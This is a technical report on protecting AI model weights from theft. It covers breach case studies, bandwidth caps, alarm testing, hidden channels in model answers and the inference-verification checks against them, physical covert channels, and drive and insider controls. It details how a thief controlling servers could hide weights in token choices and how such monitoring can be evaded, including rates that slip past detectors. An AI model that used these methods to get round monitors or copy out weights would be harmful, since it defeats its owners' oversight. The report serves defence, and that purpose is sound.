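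A thief may have avoided attention while copying data from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin by sending it to many destinations. Yee, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, reports that an anonymous account began offering more than 10 petabytes of the centre's data for sale in February 2026. A person claiming to be the hacker told the researcher Marc Hofer that the copying took about six months. Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne, who reviewed samples, said the thief split the data between servers so that no single flow was large enough to attract attention. CNN could not verify the data's origin or the hacker's claims, though the experts it consulted thought the samples looked genuine.

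If the figures are right, data left at an average of 5 Gbit/s, enough to copy out the 3 TB model every 80 minutes. This would have added 55 TB a day to the site's total outbound traffic. That might not have looked strange at a centre with more than 6,000 clients, which is a reason to keep weights somewhere that sends out little other data. The sale offer was the first public sign of the theft.

Detection took much longer in the next case. Conduent (2026), an American company that handles payments for state governments, told affected people that an intruder had access to its network from 21 October 2024 until the company discovered the incident 84 days later, on 13 January 2025. The Record reports that the public first learned of the incident when payment systems stopped working, and that a ransomware gang claimed to have taken 8.5 TB. Conduent's notice confirms only that the intruder obtained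 some files.

Copying 8.5 TB over the 84 days required an average of only 9.4 Mbit/s. A 10 Mbit/s cap, which sounds strict for a large company, would not have prevented this theft if the gang had copied steadily from the first day.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, noticed the theft of its data within hours, but hackers had already been in its systems for more than three and a half years. Asia Business Daily's *Government: "SKT Negligent in USIM Leak Incident"* reports the official findings that the hacker planted the first malware on 6 August 2021 and took 9.82 GB, covering the SIM data of every subscriber, on 18 April 2025. According to a government timeline in the Asia Business Daily, the company noticed unintended data movement at 6:09 that evening and found malicious code at 11:20. South Korea's internet security agency recorded the discovery as 40 hours later, because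 the company changed the time during an interview. An outsider who wants to know how fast a company reacts should therefore ask for the original alarm, not the incident report.

A delay of a few hours was too long for SK Telecom because the stolen file was so small. AI weights are easier to protect in this respect because they are larger. In the five hours between the company's first suspicion and its discovery of the malware, a 10 Mbit/s link could have carried 22.5 GB, or 7.5 percent of a 300 GB copy of a model's weights.

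Asia News Network's *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach* reports that the hackers had also entered a server containing 291,831 phone identification numbers. The firewall logs showed no leak from that server between early December 2024 and late April 2025, but no logs existed for the preceding two and a half years. A ministry official told the Asia Business Daily (2025) that "we cannot know what happened before that".

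An AI company that keeps its logs for 90 days would be in the same position. Keeping them longer costs little compared with the value of what they protect, since a year of the chat service's flow logs would fit on one large hard drive.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers.

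Some intruders stay in a network much longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that spies plant on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Such equipment often produces the byte counts and flow logs, so an intruder who controls it may be able to falsify them. This is another reason to use a separate tap.

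IBM's annual survey of breached organisations reports longer delays. It covered 602 organisations this year, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the survey's average as 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The gap between this and Mandiant's 14 days is partly due to the different samples and to IBM's use of an average, which a few very long cases raise much more than they would a median.

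For each of these delays, the next table gives the highest bandwidth cap that would leave the copy incomplete when the delay ends, assuming the thief starts copying on the first day and uses the whole cap.

| Delay | Full file (3 TB) | Compressed copy (300 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Mandiant, median) | 20 Mbit/s | 2 Mbit/s |
| 122 days (Mandiant, espionage median) | 2.3 Mbit/s | 0.23 Mbit/s |
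| 247 days (IBM, average to containment) | 1.1 Mbit/s | 0.11 Mbit/s |
| 393 days (Mandiant, BRICKSTORM average) | 0.7 Mbit/s | 0.07 Mbit/s |

A cap at the chat service's 16 Mbit/s would barely prevent an intruder with the overall median dwell time from copying the full file, and the intruder could take the compressed copy within two days. A 1 Mbit/s cap, low enough for an internal research enclave, would still let a typical spy take four compressed copies before anyone noticed. Since half of all cases last longer than the median, a cap set exactly at these rates would fail about half the time.

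This comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect. The victims were mostly ordinary organisations with many internet connections, and an intruder may spend months looking around before copying anything. A company that sends all outbound traffic through one point and checks the byte count every day should notice a large copy much sooner, though nobody has published evidence of how much sooner.

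It is too optimistic in another way, because the statistics include only intrusions that somebody discovered. Mandiant reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases. Outsiders alerted them in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 percent, usually to demand a ransom. A spy who wants to run a stolen model in private has no reason to announce the theft, and outsiders would have little to notice. An owner of weights should therefore assume that only its own staff will find a theft.

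Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 cases, found that the quickest attackers went from first access to taking data in 72 minutes. Sending out the 300 GB copy over an uncapped gigabit line would take another 40 minutes.

The same investigators often found evidence of the attack in the victim's logs afterwards. Staff had missed it at the time because it was spread across several unconnected systems, and many of the organisations ran 50 or more security products. This supports giving one person a single figure, the day's unexplained bytes, and requiring them to account for it.

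### Testing the alarms

NIST control SC-7(10), included in the SL5 draft, calls for exfiltration tests. Its guidance also recommends comparing the volume and type of traffic with what staff expect, and watching for the regular short signals that an infected machine sends to its controller. Thiergart and colleagues add bandwidth accounting and the ability to respond.

Neither NIST nor the draft specifies how often to test the alarm. A reasonable interval is no longer than the time a thief would need to copy all the weights. If an alarm breaks the day after a monthly test, a thief with a 10 Mbit/s link has about 30 days before anyone discovers the fault, enough to copy 3.2 TB. At that speed, copying 300 GB takes 2.8 days, so the alarm would need testing at least that often, which is practical only if the tests are automated.

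The machine could send 1 GB of random data across the link at an unannounced time each day, which takes about eight minutes at 16 Mbit/s. The unexplained total should rise by exactly 1 GB. If it rises by less, a counter is wrong or somebody has interfered with it.

Larger tests should also cover the people who respond, so the staff on duty shouldn't know about them in advance. A year's programme might include:

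- 300 GB sent as fast as the cap allows, starting on a Friday evening;
- 1 GB a day for a month;
- 1 MB pieces sent to 30 destinations;
- a recorder that stops working without warning.

The last test matters because intruders often delete logs. Mandiant advises sending logs to a central store immediately and setting off an alarm when a log unexpectedly stops. The most useful result of each test is the number of gigabytes that left before somebody cut the link. Knowing only that the alarm went off is much less useful, because the whole file may have left by then.

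### Who may cut the link

The amount of data stolen is the transfer rate multiplied by the time until the link is closed, including the time people take to decide to close it. At 16 Mbit/s, a thief takes 7.2 GB an hour. Suppose the owner calculates totals every hour, an analyst needs 30 minutes to check the alarm, and closing the link takes 15 more. The thief gets about 13 GB, or 4 percent of a compressed copy. If the alarm goes off at eight on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until eight on Monday morning, the thief can take 432 GB, more than the whole compressed copy.

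Somebody with the authority to cut the link has to be on duty at all times. This is hard to arrange because cutting the link also cuts off every customer, and a junior analyst who has to call a vice-president in the middle of the night will want to be very sure first. The owner can write down in advance which alarms allow the analyst to act alone, and promise not to punish mistakes.

On a gigabit line, a theft would finish before a person could decide how to respond, so the equipment has to respond automatically. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It didn't publish the threshold that triggers a block or how often blocks happen.

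Automatic cuts and quick decisions both depend on a low rate of false alarms. If daily totals followed a bell curve, an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off by chance about once every two years. A thousand such alarms, one for each destination, would together go off more than once a day. Real traffic has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, for example when a company releases a new model, so false alarms would be more frequent.

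If false alarms come once a week and a real theft once in ten years, only about one alarm in 500 is real, and an analyst who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms will probably dismiss the real one too. Kutscher recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent, because one criminal group may hand its access to another within seconds. The advice makes sense, but it gives people more alarms to check.

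One way to reduce the load is to have different alarms trigger different responses. An unusual total for one destination might block only that destination until someone has investigated, while an unusual total for the whole site could close the link. Decoys, which Anthropic lists among its monitoring measures, can also help. If the owner puts a fake weights file in the enclave that no legitimate program ever opens, almost any attempt to read it justifies waking someone up.

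An automatic cut seems worth the disruption for the site-wide alarm. One false alarm every two years, with an hour's outage each time, would make the service unavailable 0.006 percent of the time, while the models being protected can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

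## Bounding hidden channels in answers and physical signals

Stolen data can leave inside the model's answers even when the bytes on the cable exactly match the logged answers. A thief who controls the server can replace the model's random choices among likely words with choices that encode pieces of the weights. The customer still gets a sensible answer of normal length. This is a form of steganography, the hiding of data in ordinary-looking content.

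How much data fits depends on how random the picks are. If the model gives "big" and "large" a 50 percent chance each, the choice between them can carry one bit. If the chances are 99 and 1 percent, it can carry only 0.08 bits on average, because a thief who used the rare word more often would change the statistics of the text. In general, a token can carry at most its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

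where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to candidate i. The compression tests described earlier got real conversations down to about 1.5 bits per token without losing a word, so their average entropy can't have been higher than that.

Compressing the answers doesn't help against this kind of theft, because what remains is the part that a thief can control. The public chat service from the earlier examples sends 460 billion tokens a day, or 86 GB after compression. In the worst case, nearly all of that could be stolen data, which would be enough to copy out the 3 TB model in 35 days, or a 300 GB copy in 3.5 days.

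### Filtering out unnatural text

In 2024, Karvonen proposed using a small language model to measure the perplexity of all outgoing text, or how unexpected it is, and blocking or flagging text that scores high. This works against a crude thief who encodes data by sending any token at all. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B chooses from 151,936 tokens, so such a thief could get log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits, out of each one, but the text would be gibberish that even a small model can detect.

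The filter costs little and can run after the answer is sent, so customers don't wait for it. It can also make many mistakes without much harm. In Karvonen's example, a facility that lets 100 MB of flagged text through every day would still take 20,000 days to leak a 2 TB model.

Commenters on the proposal pointed out that a thief can hide data in the entropy of natural text and still pass the filter. They also argued that the owner could compress any text predictable enough to pass, which would put a hard limit on the number of bits sent. Defenders of the filter answered that it still helps if the thief controls only some of the machines, and that an owner can use compression as well. That seems right, but if the thief controls all the servers, even a perfect filter only lowers the maximum they can hide from 17 bits per token to about 1.5.

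A cleverer filter of the same kind wouldn't lower the bound much. Rinberg and colleagues restate a cryptographic result showing that, if basic encryption is possible, somebody can in principle hide almost as much data in a text as its entropy allows, and no practical test of the text will reveal it. The owner therefore needs information about each answer that isn't in its text.

### Re-running a sample of the answers

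The owner can know which random numbers the server should have used, because anyone who has the seed they start from can generate them again. The draft SL5 standard lists monitoring for steganography among its additional measures without explaining how to do it. Rinberg and colleagues, in the March 2026 version of their paper, use the seed for this purpose. They call the method inference verification:

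1. A gateway between the servers and the customers logs every request, answer and seed, and which versions of the model and software were in use.
2. A secret random process selects some of the logged answers.
3. An isolated server re-runs them on a trusted copy of the model.
4. For each token, this server estimates how likely an honest machine was to have picked it.
5. Security staff investigate the outliers.

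The fourth step depends on how the model makes its picks. In one common method, the seed supplies a random number gᵢ for every candidate token, and the server picks the candidate with the highest value of

lᵢ / T + gᵢ

Here lᵢ is the model's own score for the candidate, and T is the temperature, which controls how often lower-scoring candidates are picked. Once the seed is fixed, only one token is correct at each position. If the log contains a different token, either the thief chose it or the two computers calculated slightly different scores.

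Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. The isolated server reads the request and the logged answer together and computes the model's predictions for every position in one pass, which typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. Because each prediction is based on the logged tokens before it, one differing token doesn't invalidate the comparison for the rest of the answer.

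The sample of answers to check can be very small. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if a thief has altered 1 percent of all answers, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered answer. At 17 bits per token, an altered answer of 600 tokens carries 1.3 KB, so a thief needs about 230 million of them to copy out 300 GB. If the chat service checks one answer in a million, or 770 a day, its sample will include about 230 altered answers by the time the copy is complete. Stealing more slowly doesn't change that number, because the copy still takes the same number of altered answers. On average, the thief gets 1.3 GB out before the service first checks an altered answer.

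But a check is useful only if it can tell an altered answer from an honest one. This is easy when the altered answer is gibberish, and much harder when the thief changes a few tokens in ways that look like rounding errors.

### Rounding errors and the first bound

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the machine adds the fours one at a time, and to 1,010 if it adds them to each other first. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are almost tied.

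Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95 percent of the points in the resulting texts, every answer that reached that point continued with the same token. Nearly all the other points had two continuations. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on their own machine, 99.8 percent of the points had only one continuation. So most of the noise in the first test probably came from OpenAI's busy and varied hardware.

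A check has to forgive such differences or it would accuse honest servers all day, and whatever it forgives, a thief can use. The first of the team's three theorems limits how much that is. Call an answer's surprise the number of bits −log₂ p, where p is the probability that an honest server with that seed would have produced it. Suppose the check accepts an answer of ℓ tokens only if its surprise is at most τ bits per token. Every accepted answer then has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there are at most 2^(ℓτ) such answers. A thief who tries to send n bits of the weights in one answer can beat blind guessing by at most

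(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^n

The counting argument for outbound data also applies to a single answer. With 600 tokens and τ at 0.1, an answer can reliably carry at most 60 bits. The chance of getting 100 bits through unflagged is less than one in a trillion.

The bound rests on assumptions that are generous to the thief, including that the recipient outside knows the seed. The theorem also includes a formula for how often the check flags an honest server, but it gives more than 100 percent for any τ below about 17 bits, so somebody has to measure the false-alarm rate.

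If the recipient doesn't know the seed, less data gets through. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens. Under their third theorem, that allows roughly 0.02 bits per token. The second theorem covers an even stricter arrangement and should give a lower number, but its printed formula gives 0.86 bits with the same inputs and probably contains a mistake.

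### The result for Qwen3-30B

The team tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model and Qwen3-30B. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of real chats, with each answer limited to 500 tokens. The team then counted how many tokens the check would accept at each position. A position with only one acceptable token can't hide any data, and a position with two can hide one bit.

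The likelihood score wrongly gave the worst possible rating to about one in 1,000 honest tokens from Qwen3-30B. The team therefore added a second test, which checks how highly the model ranks a token before the random numbers are applied. A token that fails the likelihood test but ranks among the top eight counts as suspicious, and one that fails both tests counts as dangerous.

With both tests, less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical capacity of Qwen3-30B's answers remained usable, which slows a thief down by a factor of at least 200. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that this is a percentage of the 17 bits that a completely free choice of token could carry. It therefore amounts to a little under 0.1 bits per token, which is like having two acceptable tokens at one position in twelve.

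The factor of 200 therefore compares inference verification with no check at all, under which a thief could send gibberish. Inference verification is about 17 times better than a perfect perplexity filter. The next table applies each ceiling to the chat service.

| Check on the answers | Hidden bits per token, at most | Hidden data per day | Time for 3 TB | Time for 300 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
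| None, and no compression or cap | 17 | 990 GB | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Perfect perplexity filter | 1.5 | 86 GB | 35 days | 3.5 days |
| Inference verification | 0.09 | 4.9 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| The same, if the recipient lacks the seed | 0.02 | 1.2 GB | 7 years | 9 months |

For a service that sends out 1 TB of answers a day, 0.5 percent is 5 GB of hidden data, so copying out the 3 TB model would take 600 days. It would take less than 38 days if the thief first compressed the model by a factor of 16, which Brown and Mazeika consider achievable (*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*). This calculation should start from the uncompressed answers, because compression shrinks the text but not the data hidden in it. The chat service's 86 GB of compressed text can hide 4.9 GB, or nearly 6 percent.

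A very large facility would leak much faster. Cankaya and colleagues imagine a thief who controls 200,000 graphics processors, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 bits per token, the hidden data would total 40 Mbit/s, enough to copy out the 3 TB model in a week. This is deliberately a worst case, since such a cluster would generate about 35 trillion tokens a day, more than seven times the estimate for Google's whole API.

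The thief may also be a customer who controls the prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown then drops to a factor of between 60 and 118. At a factor of 60, the 600 days would fall to 180.

### Two different false-alarm rates

Rinberg and colleagues give inconsistent rates for how often the check flags an honest token as dangerous. The abstract puts the rate for Qwen3-30B below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the introduction gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. The text of the results section gives no number and shows the trade-off only in graphs. Cankaya and colleagues read the rate as 10⁻⁴, which matches the introduction.

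If 1 percent of honest tokens raise a flag, a 600-token answer contains six flags on average, and almost every honest answer contains at least one. If the rate is 0.01 percent, about 6 percent of honest answers contain a flag, assuming that flags fall independently. The chat service would then see about 45 false alarms among its 770 daily checks. A security team could handle that many only if it didn't have to treat each flag as a break-in.

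Even the lower rate is a rough measurement. The test produced at most 250,000 tokens per model, and 0.01 percent of those is 25.

### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine many weakly suspicious tokens into one decision. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token, with fixed thresholds on four models. The rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of simulated streams of 250 honest answers. It also missed every stream from a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief's tokens all ranked high enough in the model's ordering to be classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

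Their own method keeps a running score. It looks at how close the race was between the two leading tokens whenever the log and the re-run disagree. Rounding easily explains a difference in a near-tie, but not one where the right token was well ahead. After each answer, the method multiplies the score by

1 + λ (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a difference above a set gap, and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a difference. λ is chosen from earlier answers and sets how much the next answer can change the score. If q is 5 percent and λ is at its maximum of 10, an answer with such a difference multiplies the score by 10.5, and an answer without one halves it. The full method averages seven such scores, each with its own gap.

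Honest traffic can't make the score grow on average, so by a theorem of probability, a score that starts at 1 has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm at 200 and allow another 0.5 percent for errors in q, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. This bound is far more useful to a security team than a false-alarm rate per token, as long as the live traffic resembles the honest traffic used to estimate q.

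The method caught the thief without the seed in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it never accused an honest server. A thief who knows the seed can tell which positions are near-ties, and did much better against some models:

| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Honest answers with a difference | Highest rate tested, in hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
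|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The two models at the bottom are mixtures of experts, like most very large models today. A small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, which would explain why their honest answers vary more and give a thief more room to hide data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to test it.

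At 0.03 bits per token, the chat service would leak 1.7 GB a day without setting off the alarm. A 300 GB copy would take nearly six months to leak, and the full file almost five years. The 0.03-bit rate comes from working attacks, whereas the 0.09 bits in the earlier table is an upper bound that attacks may never reach.

An owner could probably improve on this test by using more than 125 honest answers to estimate q. With 125, even a kind of difference that never occurs among them gets an allowance of 5.6 percent, all of which a thief can use without raising the score. With 100,000 honest answers, which the chat service produces every 11 seconds, the allowance would fall below 0.01 percent. The owner would have to be sure that those answers were honest and repeat the measurement after every change of model, software or hardware.

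### Removing the noise

If the re-run matched the original to the last bit, the check wouldn't need to allow for any differences. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this is possible today because most of the apparent noise isn't random. The same calculation on the same kind of chip gives the same result every time, provided the re-run also uses the same software, the same division of work between chips and the same batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one extra whole number per step.

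Cankaya tested this on several model families with two widely used inference programs and no special settings. Repeated runs were identical except for some models stored as low-precision integers, including Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of the Kimi K3 model discussed earlier. The differences arose because one piece of software let parallel additions finish in a truly unpredictable order. An owner who wants exact checks would have to avoid such software.

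The checking server doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. Its results for parts of a 4-billion-parameter model matched the chips' results exactly, across 71 million intermediate values in one test. The program is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could check 3,200 random sequences a day. Checking that many would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a thief who altered 0.1 percent of all sequences.

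Exact checking doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya found that repeated runs of several such models were identical. Nobody has shown that exact checking works on a commercial service with many kinds of hardware. If it does, a single wrong token would prove a fault or a theft, and the most important hidden channel in text would close.

### What the check has to be able to trust

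Inference verification assumes that a thief controls only the servers that generate the answers, so every other part of the verification system must remain beyond the thief's control.

The owner first needs to check the log, because a thief who also controls the gateway could record an honest answer and send a different one. A passive tap on the outgoing cable gives the owner a second record to compare with the log. Rinberg and colleagues also propose blocking any answer that has no matching request, so that a thief inside can't send extra messages.

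The checking server needs a copy of the weights, so they could be stolen from it too. But it is much easier to isolate than a public service, because it only has to send out verdicts. At one bit for each of 770 daily checks, it could work under an outbound cap far too low for stealing the weights. It can't be a clone of the main system, though, because if intruders have altered the company's software, a checking server running the same altered version will find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using an older version from before the break-in, or having separate teams run several checking servers.

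The thief must not know which answers the owner will check or be able to choose the seeds. Every seed produces a genuine answer, so re-running a request cannot reveal that the thief chose its seed. If a thief could choose among 1,000 seeds for each request, the choice would carry up to 10 bits per answer, or nearly 1 GB a day for the chat service. A machine outside the thief's control must therefore generate the seeds, and the owner must limit how often a server can restart an answer.

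Real services also use shortcuts that the tests left out. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any token that is likely enough, which would leave more room for hidden data. The tests also covered only text, not images, sound or video.

These conditions are realistic for a company defending itself, because it can put different people in charge of the gateway, the seeds and the checking server. But an operator who wants the weights copied out controls all three. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a version for that case, in which all traffic passes through the inspector's equipment and the operator must show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well.

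### Timing, packet order and failed answers

Rinberg and colleagues assume that data leaves only through the content of the answers. But the timing and order of packets can also carry information, without adding to the number of bytes sent or changing any tokens.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of the hidden channel that remains if a gateway collects outgoing packets and releases them every 10 milliseconds. On a 100 Gbit/s line with 200-byte packets, up to 625,000 packets fit into each interval, so the number sent can carry about 19 bits per interval, or 1,900 bits per second. At that rate, the 3 TB model would take 400 years to leave, and a 300 GB copy would take 40 years.

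Packet order is a much bigger problem. They give no figure for it, but n packets from different connections can leave in n! orders, which can carry at most log₂(n!) bits.

| Line | Packets per 10 ms | Ceiling from packet order | Time for 3 TB | Time for 300 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 625,000 | 1.1 Gbit/s | 6 hours | 36 minutes |
| 16 Mbit/s | 100 | 52 kbit/s | 14 years | 17 months |

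These are mathematical limits, and a real channel would be slower because networks reorder and lose packets. On a fast line, this limit is higher than the one for data hidden in the answers, but the channel is easier to reduce. If the gateway sends a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order, the order carries no information. The opening and closing of connections can still carry some, but Cankaya and colleagues expect it to be far less. The gateway should also overwrite the parts of packet headers that a sender can fill in freely.

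A server can also signal by failing. If answers can be 8,000 tokens long, the point where one breaks off can carry up to 13 bits. At the failure rates Meta published for its training hardware, 200,000 processors should have about 96 failures a day. A thief who stayed within that number could send about 1,200 bits a day, and would need more than 50 million years to send the 3 TB model.

### Radio, light, sound and heat

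Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, light, sound and heat, all of which vary with what the machine is doing. Software that has taken over a computer can therefore signal to a nearby receiver without using a network. Security specialists call such a path a covert channel, a term that also covers the timing channels above.

American guidance on how fast a covert channel may be dates to 1985, when the Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. It classed a channel of more than 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The next table compares its three thresholds with the size of the imaginary model.

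| Rate | Orange Book guidance | Time for 3 TB | Time for 300 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit/s | Systems should be able to audit faster channels | 7.6 million years | 760,000 years |
| 1 bit/s | Slower channels are acceptable in most settings | 760,000 years | 76,000 years |
| 100 bit/s | Faster channels count as high | 7,600 years | 760 years |

The Department of Defense wrote these rules to protect classified documents. A channel of 1 bit per second can leak a ten-page text of 30 KB in less than three days. The same thresholds are extremely strict for a file of several terabytes, so an owner of model weights can tolerate much faster channels.

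Laboratories have since demonstrated some. The rates below are approximate and cover work from about the past decade.

| Signal | Demonstrated rates | 3 TB at the fastest rate | 300 GB at the fastest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | A few bits per hour | Over 300 million years | Over 30 million years |
| Sound | Under 1 to about 200 bit/s | 3,800 years | 380 years |
| Light | A few bits to about 100,000 bit/s | 7.6 years | 9 months |
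| Electromagnetic | About 1 to 300,000 bit/s | 2.5 years | 3 months |

Most electromagnetic demonstrations, many of them by Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University, reached 1,000 bits per second or less, and at that rate the 3 TB model would take 760 years to send. The highest rates each come from a single experiment. Zhan and colleagues reported the electromagnetic record in 2020, and Kühnapfel and colleagues reported the optical record in 2021. Both are slow compared with a network cable, but three months is short enough to worry about, and several machines signalling at once could in principle be faster. However, these tests were done at close range with a cooperative setup, and a thief would need to keep a receiver near a guarded building for months.

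Emission security, which the American government long called TEMPEST, reduces what such a receiver can pick up. Thiergart and colleagues require it for every area of a facility where someone could reach the weights over the network. The whole area must have radio shielding, and the racks that process the weights need their own shielded enclosure. Dedicated power equipment must keep signals off the electricity supply, and the walls must muffle sound. The draft prohibits windows unless safety rules require them, and any windows must stay shut and block both radio waves and light. It also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside.

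Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives an idea of how much shielding helps:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in use, S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N is the power of the noise. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, weakening it reduces capacity only slightly. Once the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity falls in proportion to signal power, so a shield that lets through a thousandth of the power also cuts the data rate to a thousandth. That would turn the three months in the table into more than 250 years. The benefit depends on the shield having no gaps, because a badly sealed door or cable opening can let out more of the signal than the walls do.

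Shielding matters even where covert channels are too slow to leak the weights, because they may still be fast enough to leak an encryption key. A key usually has 256 bits, which take about four minutes to send at 1 bit per second. The Orange Book treats channels slower than that as acceptable in most settings. If a thief already has an encrypted backup of the weights, or an encrypted drive that went missing between two data centres, they need only the key. An owner therefore can't assume that an encrypted copy outside the boundary is safe just because every covert channel is too slow to send 3 TB.

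## Controlling removable media and insiders

A drive that writes 1 GB per second can copy the whole 3 TB model in 50 minutes. None of that data crosses a monitored cable, so the byte counter, the flow log and the packet recorder would all accurately show ordinary traffic.

Portable solid-state drives the size of a bank card hold up to 8 TB, and the largest data-centre drives hold more than 100 TB. A 300 GB compressed copy fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Someone who carried out one 8 TB drive a day would move data at an average of 740 Mbit/s, 46 times the cap worked out earlier for the public chat service. An owner who wants to show that no full copy left therefore has to control the storage devices people carry out of the building as well as the outbound network traffic.

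### Six controls on drives and devices

The first SL5 draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare and doesn't yet set rules for ports, exit searches or the destruction of drives. Sites that handle classified material have long used such rules, and an owner of model weights can adopt them.

Staff can disable a server's USB ports in its settings or block them with locking plugs. Monitoring software can then log every attempt to connect a device, with the time and the device's serial number. But an administrator can switch a port back on, and a thief doesn't need one if they can copy the weights to a drive already in the server and pull it out, so the server should raise an alarm when a drive is disconnected. Unused network sockets are also a risk, because a laptop plugged into a 10 Gbit/s socket inside the boundary could receive 3 TB in 40 minutes without any of it crossing the capped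 link.

A ban on personal devices requires staff to leave phones, watches and laptops in lockers outside. Some ordinary phones have 1 TB of storage, enough for three compressed copies of the weights. The ban mainly helps the guards, who can treat any device they find as a violation without working out what is on it. Locker and entry records cover only the devices people handed over. Repair technicians are the usual exception because they bring diagnostic laptops, so the site should lend them a laptop that stays on site.

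The owner can also record every drive in a ledger when it arrives, with its serial number, capacity, location and the person responsible for it. Any drive that isn't in a server gets a numbered seal. Servers can report the serial numbers of their own drives, so software can check most of the ledger every day, while staff count the drives in cupboards by hand. The ledger misses drives smuggled in, and an intact seal doesn't show what someone copied onto the drive before sealing it.

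Staff may have weeks to notice a theft over a capped link, but guards at the exit have only one chance to catch a drive. If they search one person in ten, a thief with a drive has a 90 percent chance of leaving with it. If they search everyone but overlook half the hidden memory cards, a thief with a card has a 50 percent chance. The search record lists who left, when, and what the guards found, so it can't include anything they overlooked. Thiergart and colleagues require mantraps, small rooms with two doors that can't both open at once, at every entry and exit of the protected area, where guards can search people one at a time. Thieves can still get drives out through the loading dock, in the rubbish, or during a fire alarm, when everyone walks out together.

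The same draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times, so the door log contains at least two names for every visit. It also requires a constant escort for anyone without the highest clearance, including suppliers' staff, and a log of everything they do. The two-person rule fails if the two people collude, or if one doesn't understand what the other is doing, because fifty minutes of copying to a drive can look much like a routine repair.

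Motion detectors monitor the area when it is empty. For material that isn't locked away, the draft calls for guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes. That is long enough to copy 300 GB at 1 GB per second, so the guards need to secure the exits first.

The last control covers failed drives and retired servers. A drive that a server can no longer use may still be readable in a specialist's laboratory, and staff can't reliably erase a drive that doesn't respond. If a data centre has 10,000 drives and 1 percent fail each year, it must dispose of 100 drives a year, any of which might hold a full copy of the weights. Manufacturers often want faulty drives back under warranty, so the owner has to buy drives on terms that let it keep them. Two people can then watch a shredder destroy each drive, film it and sign for the serial number. The record doesn't reveal whether someone copied the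 drive beforehand, and a thief could keep a failed drive by putting its label on another one that is shredded instead. Anthropic listed "secure destruction of media" among its physical controls in 2025 but didn't describe the procedure.

### Accounting for drives that have to leave

Drives also leave for legitimate reasons. Under the SL5 draft, anything too large for the capped link leaves on encrypted media, so the largest transfers use the one route that network records don't cover.

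The counting argument has to include these drives at their full capacity unless the owner can show what was on them. If a site stays within a network budget of 30 GB for a year and ships one 8 TB drive, up to 8.03 TB could have left the site, enough for two full copies of the model and most of a third.

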